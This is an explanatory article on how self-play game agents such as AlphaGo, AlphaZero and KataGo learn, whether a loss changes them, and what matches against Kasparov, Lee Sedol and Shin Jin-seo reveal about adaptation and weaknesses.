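# How superhuman game agents respond when a human finds a weakness: self-play, opponent modelling and retraining

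## How game agents learn from self-play and what happens to a loss

A superhuman game agent is a computer program that plays a game such as Go, chess or poker better than the best human players. Most of the well-known ones learned largely by self-play, improving over a very large number of games against current or earlier copies of themselves. The idea is decades old, but it became prominent after March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess)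 as well as Go. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows the same design but needs much less computing power.

Programs this strong can still have weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts learned to copy its method. Whether a program can recover after someone finds such a weakness, during a game or before the next one, depends first on how it learned and what effect a loss has on it.

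### The rules of Go

Much of the evidence comes from Go, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, which gives 361 points. Black moves first. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture them.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain is captured and removed from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Players usually speak more loosely of a group, which is one or more chains that will survive or die together.

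A group's survival depends mostly on its eyes, which are empty points or small empty areas that the group encloses. A group with one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill all its outside liberties and then play inside the eye to capture it. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone placed in either would have no liberties. Go players call such a group alive. They call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the result is often a race in which the first group to run out of liberties is captured.

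A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computer programs generally use, each side counts the points its stones occupy plus its territory, the empty points that only its stones surround. White also receives extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second. Players may not make a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may begin with several handicap stones on the board.

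Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before they count. Programs usually follow the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which the computer scores the board more or less as it stands. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a position that two humans would score as a win for it.

### Zero-sum games, best responses and equilibrium

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two players' results always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is another such game, and it is small enough to work out by hand.

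Suppose a player picks rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half of the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter, for an average score of +0.25 per round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response to this player, meaning the strategy that scores highest against one given strategy. But always playing paper is a terrible strategy in general, because anyone who notices it can switch to scissors and win every round.

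A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture wins, loses and draws equally often, so it averages 0, which is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. Against the best reply, the rock-heavy player averages 0.25 a round below this value, a shortfall game theorists call exploitability. Equilibrium play can also miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. Against somebody who always plays rock, the even mixture only breaks even on average, while paper would win every time.

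Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate an exact best response to a program. Researchers can only approximate one, usually by training a second program against the first.

### The network and the search

Older chess programs evaluated positions with features that experts had written by hand, such as the value of each piece or the safety of the king, and searched millions of positions a second. But according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found heuristics that worked for it, so Go programs had to learn from game records or self-play.

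AlphaZero and KataGo store that knowledge in a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a board position, the network's policy output assigns each legal move a probability, which should be high for good moves. Its value output estimates the result as a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. These names come from AlphaGo, which used separate policy and value networks. In the wider sense, an agent's policy is the whole rule it uses to choose moves, including any looking ahead.

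Before moving, these programs search, or look ahead from the current position, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. The network evaluates the new position once. The program then averages that value into the record of every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, it normally plays the move with the most visits.

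The interesting part is the choice of path. At each step KataGo follows the move c with the highest score on this formula, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives with a constant of 1.1:

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far below the move, P(c) is the probability from the policy output, N(c) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the number of visits to all the moves available there. Suppose N is 100 and one move has an average value of 0.50, a policy probability of 0.6 and 80 visits. It scores 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. A second move has an average value of 0.40, a policy probability of 0.1 and 4 visits. It scores 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, so the next walk goes to the second move. The formula thus makes the program return from time to time to moves it has rarely visited, though far less often to those the policy output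 rates as nearly worthless.

Search is usually measured in visits per move. AlphaZero used 800 during training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the superhuman threshold for a KataGo network from late 2023 at 64 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that an earlier network with 4,096 visits was much stronger than the best human players.

Search contributes a great deal to this strength. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest policy probability, without search. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.

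The search depends on the network's estimates of how good each position is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that averaging over many positions tends to cancel out the network's errors. That is plausible when some estimates are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same way, the errors don't cancel, and more search helps only if it reaches the point where the mistake becomes obvious.

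### The self-play loop

Training begins with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides, running a search for every move. It stores each position with the share of search visits each move received and, once the game is over, the winner. The training procedure then draws a random batch of stored positions and adjusts the weights to bring the policy output closer to the stored visit shares and the value output closer to the game results. The program plays the next games with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

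The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the raw policy output. Training the policy output to imitate the search makes the network stronger, which improves the next search and gives the network a better target to imitate. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in about three days.

Programs differ in when they start using new weights. AlphaGo Zero required a new version to win 55% of its games against the best earlier one, whereas AlphaZero always used its latest weights. In Wu's original run, a KataGo candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 test games. KataGo also drew its training batches from a moving window of recent data, which grew from 250,000 samples to about 22 million. The run produced about 241 million samples in total, so most had dropped out of the window by the end. What the network learned from an early game lasted only to the extent that the weights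 retained it or later games repeated it.

The agent generates its own training data, so positions that neither side would choose to enter are rare in it. Developers add some randomness to counter this. AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each search. Wu also gave Black extra free moves in 5% of KataGo's games, forced strange openings in another 5%, and branched off to try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, partly to show the network positions that would never normally arise in high-level play. Later runs also used a limited amount of outside data. According to KataGo's documentation, this had mild benefits against some opponents and clearer ones in analysing situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

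### The loss function

"Loss" has two meanings here. Besides a lost game, it is the technical name for the number that training tries to make small, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs were. For one stored position, AlphaZero's loss is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The symbols are these:

- z is the result of the game for the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a defeat.
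- v is the network's value output for the position, its prediction of z.
- π is the list of move probabilities from the search, in proportion to the visits.
- p is the list of move probabilities from the policy output. The product π · log p multiplies each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p and adds up the results.
- θ stands for all the weights of the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant.

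The middle term is smallest when p equals π. If the search divides its visits 70 to 30 between two moves and the policy output gives them equal probability, the term is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 when the policy output matches the search. The last term is a penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its data.

A defeat affects the training loss through the term (z − v)², where z is the game's result and v is the value output. Suppose the value output for some position is 0.9, a near-certain win, but the player to move goes on to lose. Then z = −1, and the squared error is (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61. If the player had won, the error would have been 0.01. Training reduces the loss by gradient descent, which shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, with larger shifts where the error is steeper. The unexpected defeat therefore lowers the value output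 much more than the expected win would have raised it.

But it is one position among very many. AlphaZero trained on batches of 4,096 positions and made 700,000 updates, so it processed about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The same weights also produce the values of all the other positions, many of which may look similar and have ended in wins. If the network cannot tell 1,000 such positions apart, and 950 of them led to wins and 50 to defeats, the value that minimises the squared error is their average result, 0.9. One more defeat lowers that value only to 0.898. The prediction will change substantially only if the surprising result recurs many times or the network learns a feature that separates the losing positions from the rest.

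KataGo calculates the error slightly differently, by predicting the probabilities of winning and losing and taking 1.5 times the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a 95% chance of winning, so the error is about 4.5 (1.5 × 3.0) after a defeat and 0.08 after a win. In the run Wu describes, each game produced roughly 57 samples. With a window of 22 million samples, a single game supplied about one part in 380,000 of the data used for training batches.

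When a network learns only from results, every position in which the losing side was to move gets the same −1, even if that side was doing well at the time. Wu observes that if a game turned on a misjudgement in one region of the board, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. He therefore had KataGo also predict who would own each point at the end, which directs the correction to the area the network misjudged. In his tests, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without these ownership predictions and similar ones for the score.

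Defeat is common in self-play training because the agent plays both sides, so it wins and loses every game that isn't a draw.

### Fixed weights and defeats outside training

The agent learns from the games in its training data, and a game lost to an outside opponent is normally not added to that data. Wang and colleagues write that deployed models commonly have fixed weights, and they assumed this for their attack. An agent with fixed weights that loses one game plays the next with the same network.

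*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports 1,000 games of chess between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It played these games after its training had finished, so the six losses were used to measure the program and did not change it.

Volunteers have helped train KataGo for years, but their computers contribute games that KataGo plays against itself. Beating a downloaded copy at home does not change its weights, and a single added game would make little difference anyway. In late 2026, the KataGo training site listed about 106 million training games and 5.4 billion rows of data since November 2020, with some 408,000 new games in the latest week.

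For an agent to learn to handle a particular difficulty, developers have to include many examples of it in training. Wu's team did this with a single famous Go problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. They also cut the data window roughly in half so that the new games would fill it sooner, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. KataGo's developer responded similarly to the discovery of the attack. Tseng and colleagues report that since December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games have started from hand-written positions that reproduce the attacker's strategy. In both cases, a person had recognised the problem and chosen the positions.

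A program with fixed weights can still play differently from one game to the next. It runs a new search as the position changes, so its moves depend on what the opponent plays. There is also randomness in the search and, at some settings, in the final choice of move. A human who repeats a winning line may well get a different reply the second time, but that alone does not show that the program learned from the loss.

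## What it means for an agent to adapt

Spectators often say a program has adapted when it gives a new reply to an old line, when its developers retrain it, or when a programmer changes a setting shortly before a game. The differences matter to an opponent who has found a weakness, because a new search may produce a better reply by luck and the old one again the next day, whereas retraining can remove the weakness for every opponent.

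### Five kinds of adaptation

| Kind | What changes | Where the information sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search | Visit counts and average values for the positions ahead | The search tree, in working memory | Usually one move; parts may survive until the game ends |
| Memory carried through a match | A summary or record of earlier moves or games | A network's internal state, or a file of past games | Until someone resets it |
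| Opponent model | An estimate of how one player chooses moves | A separate table or network | As long as the developers keep it |
| Weight update | The network's parameters | The network itself | Until later training overwrites it |
| Change by the human team | Settings, opening moves, code or hardware | The program's files and the machine | Until the team reverses it |

All the programs described so far run a new search before each move, and the opponent affects that search only through the position. This was already true of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. Popyack (1996) explained in *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that in the middle of a game, Deep Blue worked out each move as though it were the first move of a new game.

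An agent with memory must keep information from one move to the next. Some agents do this with a recurrent network, whose internal state changes during play while its weights stay fixed. This lets the agent respond to what happened earlier without further training.

An opponent model is an estimate of how a particular opponent plays. If an opponent has played rock in 50 of 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a program might put the chance of rock on the next round at 50% and choose paper. The estimate is separate from the rest of the program, so developers can read it, and can delete it without affecting play against anyone else.

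A weight update changes how the agent plays against every opponent, because it uses the same network against all of them. In principle, developers could update the weights after every game. The poker program Libratus did something related by computing additions to its strategy overnight during a match.

When a human team makes the change, its members watch a game, decide what went wrong and alter the program. The program doesn't need to be able to learn.

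### The same-position test

A simple test identifies adaptation to a particular player. Put the agent in the same position against two opponents with different records, perhaps one who has always attacked and one who has always defended. If its choices are the same, it is not adapting to the player. Write s for the position, h for the opponent's record, and π(a | s, h) for the probability that the agent plays move a. An agent that does not adapt to the player satisfies

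π(a | s, h₁) = π(a | s, h₂)

for every position s, every move a and any two records h₁ and h₂.

The test compares probabilities because a single different move is weak evidence that an agent has adapted. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan asked whether Deep Blue always made the same move in a given position, and its designer Feng-hsiung Hsu said no. Many processors searched in parallel, so the same program on the same hardware could behave differently when restarted.

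Suppose an agent plays a certain move in 60 of 100 trials against the first opponent and 68 of 100 against the second. The gap is about 1.2 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, so it could easily be luck. With the same percentages over 1,000 trials each, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, and luck would be a poor explanation. The tester also has to keep the agent's weights, settings and amount of search constant, and to try many positions, since an agent may adapt in only some of them.

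An agent adapts, in the sense used here, if its choice of move in a given position depends on its opponent. Running a new search doesn't count, because the search tree depends on the position and not on the opponent. An opponent model counts if its estimate influences the move, and so does a memory that retains something about the player. The choice doesn't have to be better, so an agent that misreads its opponent also counts as adapting.

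Updating its weights can let a program learn from a player's games without adapting to that player. Suppose a program loses to Player A on Monday, and its developers retrain it overnight on many positions like the ones it lost. On Tuesday it may well play those positions differently, but it uses the same new weights against everyone, so it gives A and a stranger the same reply. For a player with a winning trick, this may be worse than facing an opponent model, because the repair also works against anyone who copies the trick.

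### Hard cases

Many Go networks receive some of the game's recent history as well as the current board. AlphaGo Zero's network takes the current position and the seven before it, and KataGo's takes the locations of the last five moves. One reason is that the rule against recreating an earlier position can make a move illegal when nothing on the current board shows it. Two games may therefore reach the same arrangement of stones by different routes and get different replies. It makes sense to treat this recent history as part of the position. Two opponents who reach the same arrangement by the same last moves then get the same reply, whatever they did in earlier games. A network could in principle infer from a few clumsy moves that its opponent is weak, which would be a very short-lived kind of memory. Self-play does little to train this ability because the two sides are usually about equally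 strong.

AlphaGo and its successors also keep part of the search tree from one move to the next. Once the opponent replies, the program keeps the branch for that reply and discards the others. The next search may begin with several hundred visits already in place if the reply was expected, but with only two or three if the previous search had almost ignored it. The program can therefore have different amounts of analysis for the same position depending on how the game reached it, and this occasionally leads it to a different move. However, the retained numbers are estimates of positions, made with the same network for both sides, and contain no information about the player's habits. Emptying the tree before each trial removes the difference in analysis.

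When operators change a machine's settings between games, whether "the agent" adapts depends on whether the term includes the operators. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists a table called "contempt", which adjusted the value of a draw according to the opponent and the match situation. Suppose the machine evaluates its position at minus a tenth of a pawn and can force a draw. If a draw counts as 0, it takes the draw. If its operators expect a weak opponent and set the value of a draw at minus two tenths, it plays on. The operators and the machine together pass the same-position test because they treat two opponents differently, but the machine alone does not, because with that setting it would play on against anybody.

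Deep Blue's store of past games is harder to classify. Popyack pointed out that anyone who beat the machine should in theory be able to beat it again by repeating the same moves. He said this might fail in practice because of the parallel search, and because the machine's games against Kasparov went into its opening database, so that at some point it would stop repeating a losing line. Campbell and colleagues describe how Deep Blue used a database of this kind, with 700,000 grandmaster games. A move received a bonus of up to half a pawn, depending on how often strong players had chosen it, how recently, and with what results. A file of games can therefore act as a memory that lasts beyond a match, although the weights never change. But it records moves and results, so a stranger who played the same opening would meet the same improved reply.

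### Deep Blue against Kasparov

People wrote and tuned Deep Blue's evaluation function, the formula for scoring positions, mostly by hand, and the program did not learn by self-play. Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match but won the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that he studied the program's play after that defeat, identified weaknesses, and then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. Murray Campbell of the IBM team told Horgan that the rules allowed them to "patch holes" between games, but that they had not done so because they would have had no time to test a change thoroughly.

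The Deep Blue team had 15 months before the rematch with Kasparov. Campbell and colleagues report that the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, and expanded the evaluation function from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features dealt with specific problems from the 1996 games. Others came from Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster IBM hired to look for weaknesses. He played what Hsu called take-back chess, in which he could retract his own moves until he found one the machine answered badly.

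One of his discoveries, he told the New York Times for *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), was that the machine always exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a file, a column of the chessboard, for its rook. The team responded by giving the machine credit for having the rook in place before the file opened. Campbell said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the team could do little about some other problems because part of the program was built into the chips.

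Deep Blue won the nine-day rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. It is less clear how much the team changed the machine during the match, though the rules gave them a lot of freedom. Gherrity (1997), in *DB Tweaking Between Games*, quoted a rule that let IBM replace any hardware or software even during play, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move.

Some of the changes to Deep Blue are well documented. Campbell and colleagues write that they chose a set of openings before each game, based on the match situation and earlier games with the same colour, and made last-minute corrections in a small "override" book. They had prepared most heavily for the openings they expected from Kasparov, but none of that preparation came up. The team also fixed a bug before game 2 that had caused the machine to play a random move in game 1, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*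 (2017).

Kasparov won game 1 by playing slowly and waiting for the machine to make positional mistakes. He later said this strategy worked perfectly once and never again in the match. In game 2 the machine outmanoeuvred him. In *A new era*, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, two members of his camp, inferred that IBM had modified the scoring function between the two games. They admitted that they had no solid evidence, and considered that IBM's team might instead have hidden the machine's abilities in game 1.

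An overnight adjustment was technically possible. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu said that software controlled the weights of the evaluation function. He also said that just before the match the team had raised all the king-safety values so far that they hit a ceiling, so in game 1 the machine could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. A team that noticed this could have lowered the values before the next game.

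But the play in game 2 does not need such an explanation. Deep Blue placed its rooks on a file before opening it, an idea from Benjamin's laboratory sessions that Hsu said the team had built into the chip beforehand. Benjamin later attributed another important move in the game, the pawn advance on move 26, to the same work. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich also found it suspicious that the machine usually took three or four minutes over a move and then spent fifteen on one. Campbell and colleagues describe the rule that caused long searches of this kind. If the score of the best move dropped by 15 points or more during a search, the machine could use up to about a third of its remaining time to look for something better.

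The two games also began with different openings, so nobody saw the machine play the same position twice. To settle the question, someone would have to run the game 1 program on the positions from game 2 and see whether it chose the same moves. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that most of the improvement came before the match and the changes between games were small. Gherrity's description, "The machine wasn't doing the learning, the people were," is accurate in either case.

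### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, kept a public log of the match with comments from professional players, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). According to these players, Lee made difficult moves in game 1 to unsettle the program, played safely in game 2, and returned to his own style in game 3. He lost the match by losing all three games.

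Lee played White in game 4. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, with a large area in the centre that it was likely to turn into territory. Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two Black stones that were not yet firmly connected. It threatened to cut them apart and break up the centre. Commentators called the move brilliant. Black could have kept its lead with the correct reply, but AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79.

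AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning did not drop until several moves after its mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reproduces tweets in which Hassabis wrote that the value network put this chance at around 70% at move 79, and that the figure "dived on move 87". He had first written that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then clarified that he meant only the network's output. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

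AlphaGo had trouble partly because it had hardly considered Lee's move in advance. Its policy network reportedly gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. Under the search formula in the previous section, which has the same form as AlphaGo's, an untried move with that probability receives an exploration bonus of only 1.1 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.011 after 10,000 visits to the position. A move with a probability of one in ten still has the same bonus after it has been visited 999 times. AlphaGo would therefore have had almost no retained analysis to draw on when Lee played the wedge.

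That doesn't explain move 79, because by then the stone was on the board and AlphaGo could search from the actual position. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, later explained that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the correct continuation. The value network's figure of 70% suggests that it was also misjudging the positions the search did reach. The search detected the bad outcome only when the moves played had brought it close enough, so the sudden drop at move 87 came from new search. The program had received no information about Lee and would have produced much the same figures against any opponent who played those moves.

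Game 5 took place two days after game 4, which makes a real repair to the program unlikely, and Hassabis mentions no change in his log. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes him after game 4 as saying that the loss was very valuable but that the team was not yet sure what had happened. AlphaGo won game 5 after 280 moves. A commentator quoted by Hassabis thought that its move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. This is weak evidence that the program was unchanged, because the position was different and Hassabis allowed that the move might have been creative and effective. The record shows adaptation only by Lee, who a commentator said after game 4 could now read AlphaGo better.

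In June 2016, at a university in the Netherlands, Huang said that the DeepMind team had fixed the fault and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep Black's advantage. His statement is about the position where the program had failed, and the team already knew the right answer there. It is much weaker evidence about other positions where the network might be wrong for similar reasons.

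Later programs seem to handle the position easily. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by the Go analysis software company AI Sensei, found that KataGo kept a comfortable lead after Lee's wedge.

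## The difference between losing a game and having a weakness

Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo once in five games, but that single win does not show whether he had found a weakness. A much stronger player can also lose because it makes one bad mistake, gives its opponent a large handicap, or meets somebody who is good at keeping the game simple. A weakness is more serious because other people can use the same method to win again.

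### Four reasons a strong program may lose

An isolated mistake is one where a program misjudges a particular position but not similar ones. HanDol, a South Korean Go program, may have made one in 2019, when it lost a handicap game to Lee Sedol after missing that he could capture some of its stones. In *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, an online forum discussion, one player pointed out that another program, Leela Zero, found the capture after searching only a few thousand visits. Lee's clever move would probably not have helped him in a different position.

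A program can also lose because of a handicap or a limit on its computation. In Go, a weaker player who starts with an 18-point advantage can give up a net 17 points during the game and still win by one, even though the program has played as well as usual. A limit on computation makes the program weaker, as it did when AlphaGo Zero played without search.

Some styles of play reduce a program's advantage without removing it. Strong Go players lose to programs mostly through many small inaccuracies, so they do better when they face fewer difficult decisions. Suppose a player with an 18.5-point head start loses an average of 0.12 points per move over 145 moves. The losses total 17.4 points, and the player wins by 1.1. If the same player can play 25 of those moves perfectly from memory, the losses fall to 14.4 points and the winning margin rises to 4.1, even though the program's judgement is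 as good as before.

A weakness, in the strict sense, is a systematic misjudgement that even an opponent who plays worse overall can bring about repeatedly. The cyclic attack on KataGo, in which the attacker captures a large ring-shaped group, exploits the best-known example in Go.

These reasons can combine in a single game. A human might win because of both a handicap and a quiet style when neither alone would have been enough.

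### Evidence that separates them

Four kinds of evidence help to tell the reasons apart.

| Reason for the loss | Repeating the method | Weaker players | Other programs | More search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated mistake | Works only if the same position comes up | Can win only by copying the moves | Usually avoid the mistake | Often corrects it |
| Handicap or limited computation | Works while the conditions last | Need a larger handicap | Lose under the same conditions if similarly strong | Helps, especially if time was short |
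| Style that reduces the advantage | Improves results on average | Still lose, because they make larger mistakes | Probably have the same difficulty | Helps gradually |
| Weakness | Works in a large share of games | Can win | May or may not share it | May help little until the search is very large |

Enough repeated wins rule out luck. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website for the research project on the cyclic attack, reports that the attacking program won 1,000 out of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. Even an attack that worked 99.5% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of winning 1,000 games in a row.

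Wins by weaker players distinguish a weakness from a handicap much better than repeated wins do, since a player with a large enough handicap also wins nearly every game. If an amateur who normally loses to professionals can beat a program that normally beats professionals, and can do so without a handicap, then playing strength does not explain the result.

The other two tests are harder to interpret. Two programs may share a misjudgement because their developers trained them in similar ways, or one may have a weakness that the other lacks. Transfer to other programs therefore shows how common a weakness is, but a weakness found in only one program may still be serious. More search helps with almost every kind of error, so the tester has to measure how much is needed. If doubling the search prevents the loss, the cause was probably an isolated mistake or the time limit. If the program still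 loses with 100 times as much search, the network is probably misjudging the positions that the search reaches.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He lost the first and won the other two. The match was the first formal one between a leading professional and a top Go program since 2017, when the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 0–3 to a later version of AlphaGo.

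Shin, playing Black, had a two-stone handicap, which Frank Lantz calls roughly equivalent to one extra move at the start. White also received only half a point for moving second, much less than usual. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed about the match, put Black's total advantage at about 18 or 18.5 points.

*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, lists the other conditions. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move, and could not compute during Shin's time. A player could resign only when at least 30 points behind on the board or after losing a large group.

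According to Go Magic's online course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the handicap and time limits were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Most people expected Shin to lose. He told reporters that he had never beaten AI programs in practice with two stones, and had a chance only with three. Morse compared the match with the casual online games played by FineArt, a strong Chinese program. FineArt gives professionals two stones and beats them about 90% of the time, although those games allow only one minute per move.

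In Game 1, on 17 July, KataGo's second move, the third of the game, was a rare approach to one of Shin's corners, and he said that it made all his preparation useless. He had planned to keep about 13 points of his lead through the middle of the game and then hold on. He avoided fighting at first and made no serious mistakes in the opening, but his lead slowly shrank. The Yangcheng Evening News identifies his push at move 90 as the error that KataGo punished. Shin then had to try to capture KataGo's stones in the centre, failed, lost a large group of his own and resigned.

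Shin attributed the defeat mainly to his state of mind. According to Morse's account of an interview, Shin took the strange move to mean that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. He became too defensive, and later felt he had to play too aggressively to make up for it.

For game 2, on 19 July, Shin chose the flying knife, an unusually long and complicated joseki (a sequence of moves in one corner that players have studied in advance). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), also in the Yangcheng Evening News, explains that he wanted to fill a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Morse added that Shin had learned the correct replies from KataGo itself, which in practice made the difficult choices in that corner easy for him. KataGo has no information that its opponent is a human who may have memorised the sequence.

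The rest of game 2 was less controlled. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that for a time he thought he was losing. He calmed down, found the right reply and played the final stage accurately. He won by 4.5 points in 290 moves, after about four hours and 50 minutes, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (Cheon, 2026), a report in the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo.

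Game 3, on 21 July, was quieter. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes a contest over territory with no major fight in the middle, which matched Shin's plan to avoid fighting. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. He won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. According to Morse's analysis, Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to simplify the position.

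Shin said he had won by playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), from the South Korean news site Edaily. Yet his nickname combines his name with the Korean word for artificial intelligence. He reportedly practises with AI for more than ten hours a day, and his moves match its recommendations 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

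He also gave an explanation based on how the program plays. Live in the Future, a website that comments on AI, quotes him as telling the Korea Economic Daily that "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect". He meant that KataGo does not take low-probability gambles when it falls behind. A gamble that works only if the opponent makes a mistake is usually a bad choice against an equally strong player, but it may be the best way to beat a human who is ahead.

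If Shin is right, this is a systematic habit that opponents can use repeatedly, but it does not meet the definition of a weakness. An opponent benefits from it only while ahead, and an ordinary amateur would soon lose an 18-point lead to KataGo's normal moves.

### KataGo's network and settings

The newspaper reports give KataGo's hardware and time limit, but neither they nor Morse names the network it used or says whether its operators changed any settings between games. The organisers or KataGo's developers may have published this information.

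The missing details matter because KataGo has optional settings for handicap games, which make it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent. Morse said some of these features "were tuned down a little bit" for the match. He suggested the organisers might use the full handicap mode next year and let KataGo compute while Shin is thinking.

The strange move in game 1 is hard to reconcile with this account. Morse at first took it as a sign that the handicap mode was on. Randomness in the search could have produced the move with ordinary settings, but he considered that "astoundingly unlikely". KataGo began game 3 differently from the first two games, with a plain opening. Somebody may have changed a setting after game 1, or the strange move may have been a very rare random choice.

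Anyone with the right hardware could investigate this, because KataGo is free to download. A tester could set up the position before the strange move and run each likely network several thousand times, with the handicap mode on and off. If KataGo chose the move once in 20 trials with the mode on and once in 10,000 with it off, the move would be 500 times as likely with the mode on, which would be strong evidence that it was on in game 1. The same test on the openings of games 2 and 3 could show whether the settings had changed.

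Until someone does this, the match is poor evidence about whether KataGo adapted to Shin. Its different opening in game 3 could have come from randomness or its operators, and nothing suggests that it learned from the first two games.

### What three handicap games can show

If the handicap gave Shin an 18.5-point lead at the start, he gave up about 14 of those points in game 2 and 7 in game 3, so he would have lost both games with the same moves and no handicap.

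Morse noted that giving up 7 points is astonishingly little. Moving first is worth roughly that much, so the figure seems to imply that Shin could have kept an even game close if he had moved first without giving White compensation. Morse did not believe this, with good reason. A player with a large lead can give up points to simplify the game, but in an even game Shin would have had to take more risks. KataGo would also have been playing from a different position, so the 7 points do not measure their difference in strength.

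Live in the Future argues that style was decisive. It describes game 1 as aggressive and the other two as disciplined, and calculates that the gap between the players fell from more than 18 points to 13.5 and then 7. The pattern is suggestive, but the games do not fit these labels very well. Shin played defensively at the start of game 1 and became aggressive only after losing much of his advantage. Game 2 included a serious fight, and Morse thought Shin's survival in it was one of the most impressive parts of the match. The difference between games 1 and 2 may have had more to do with Shin's preparation and composure than with whether he fought.

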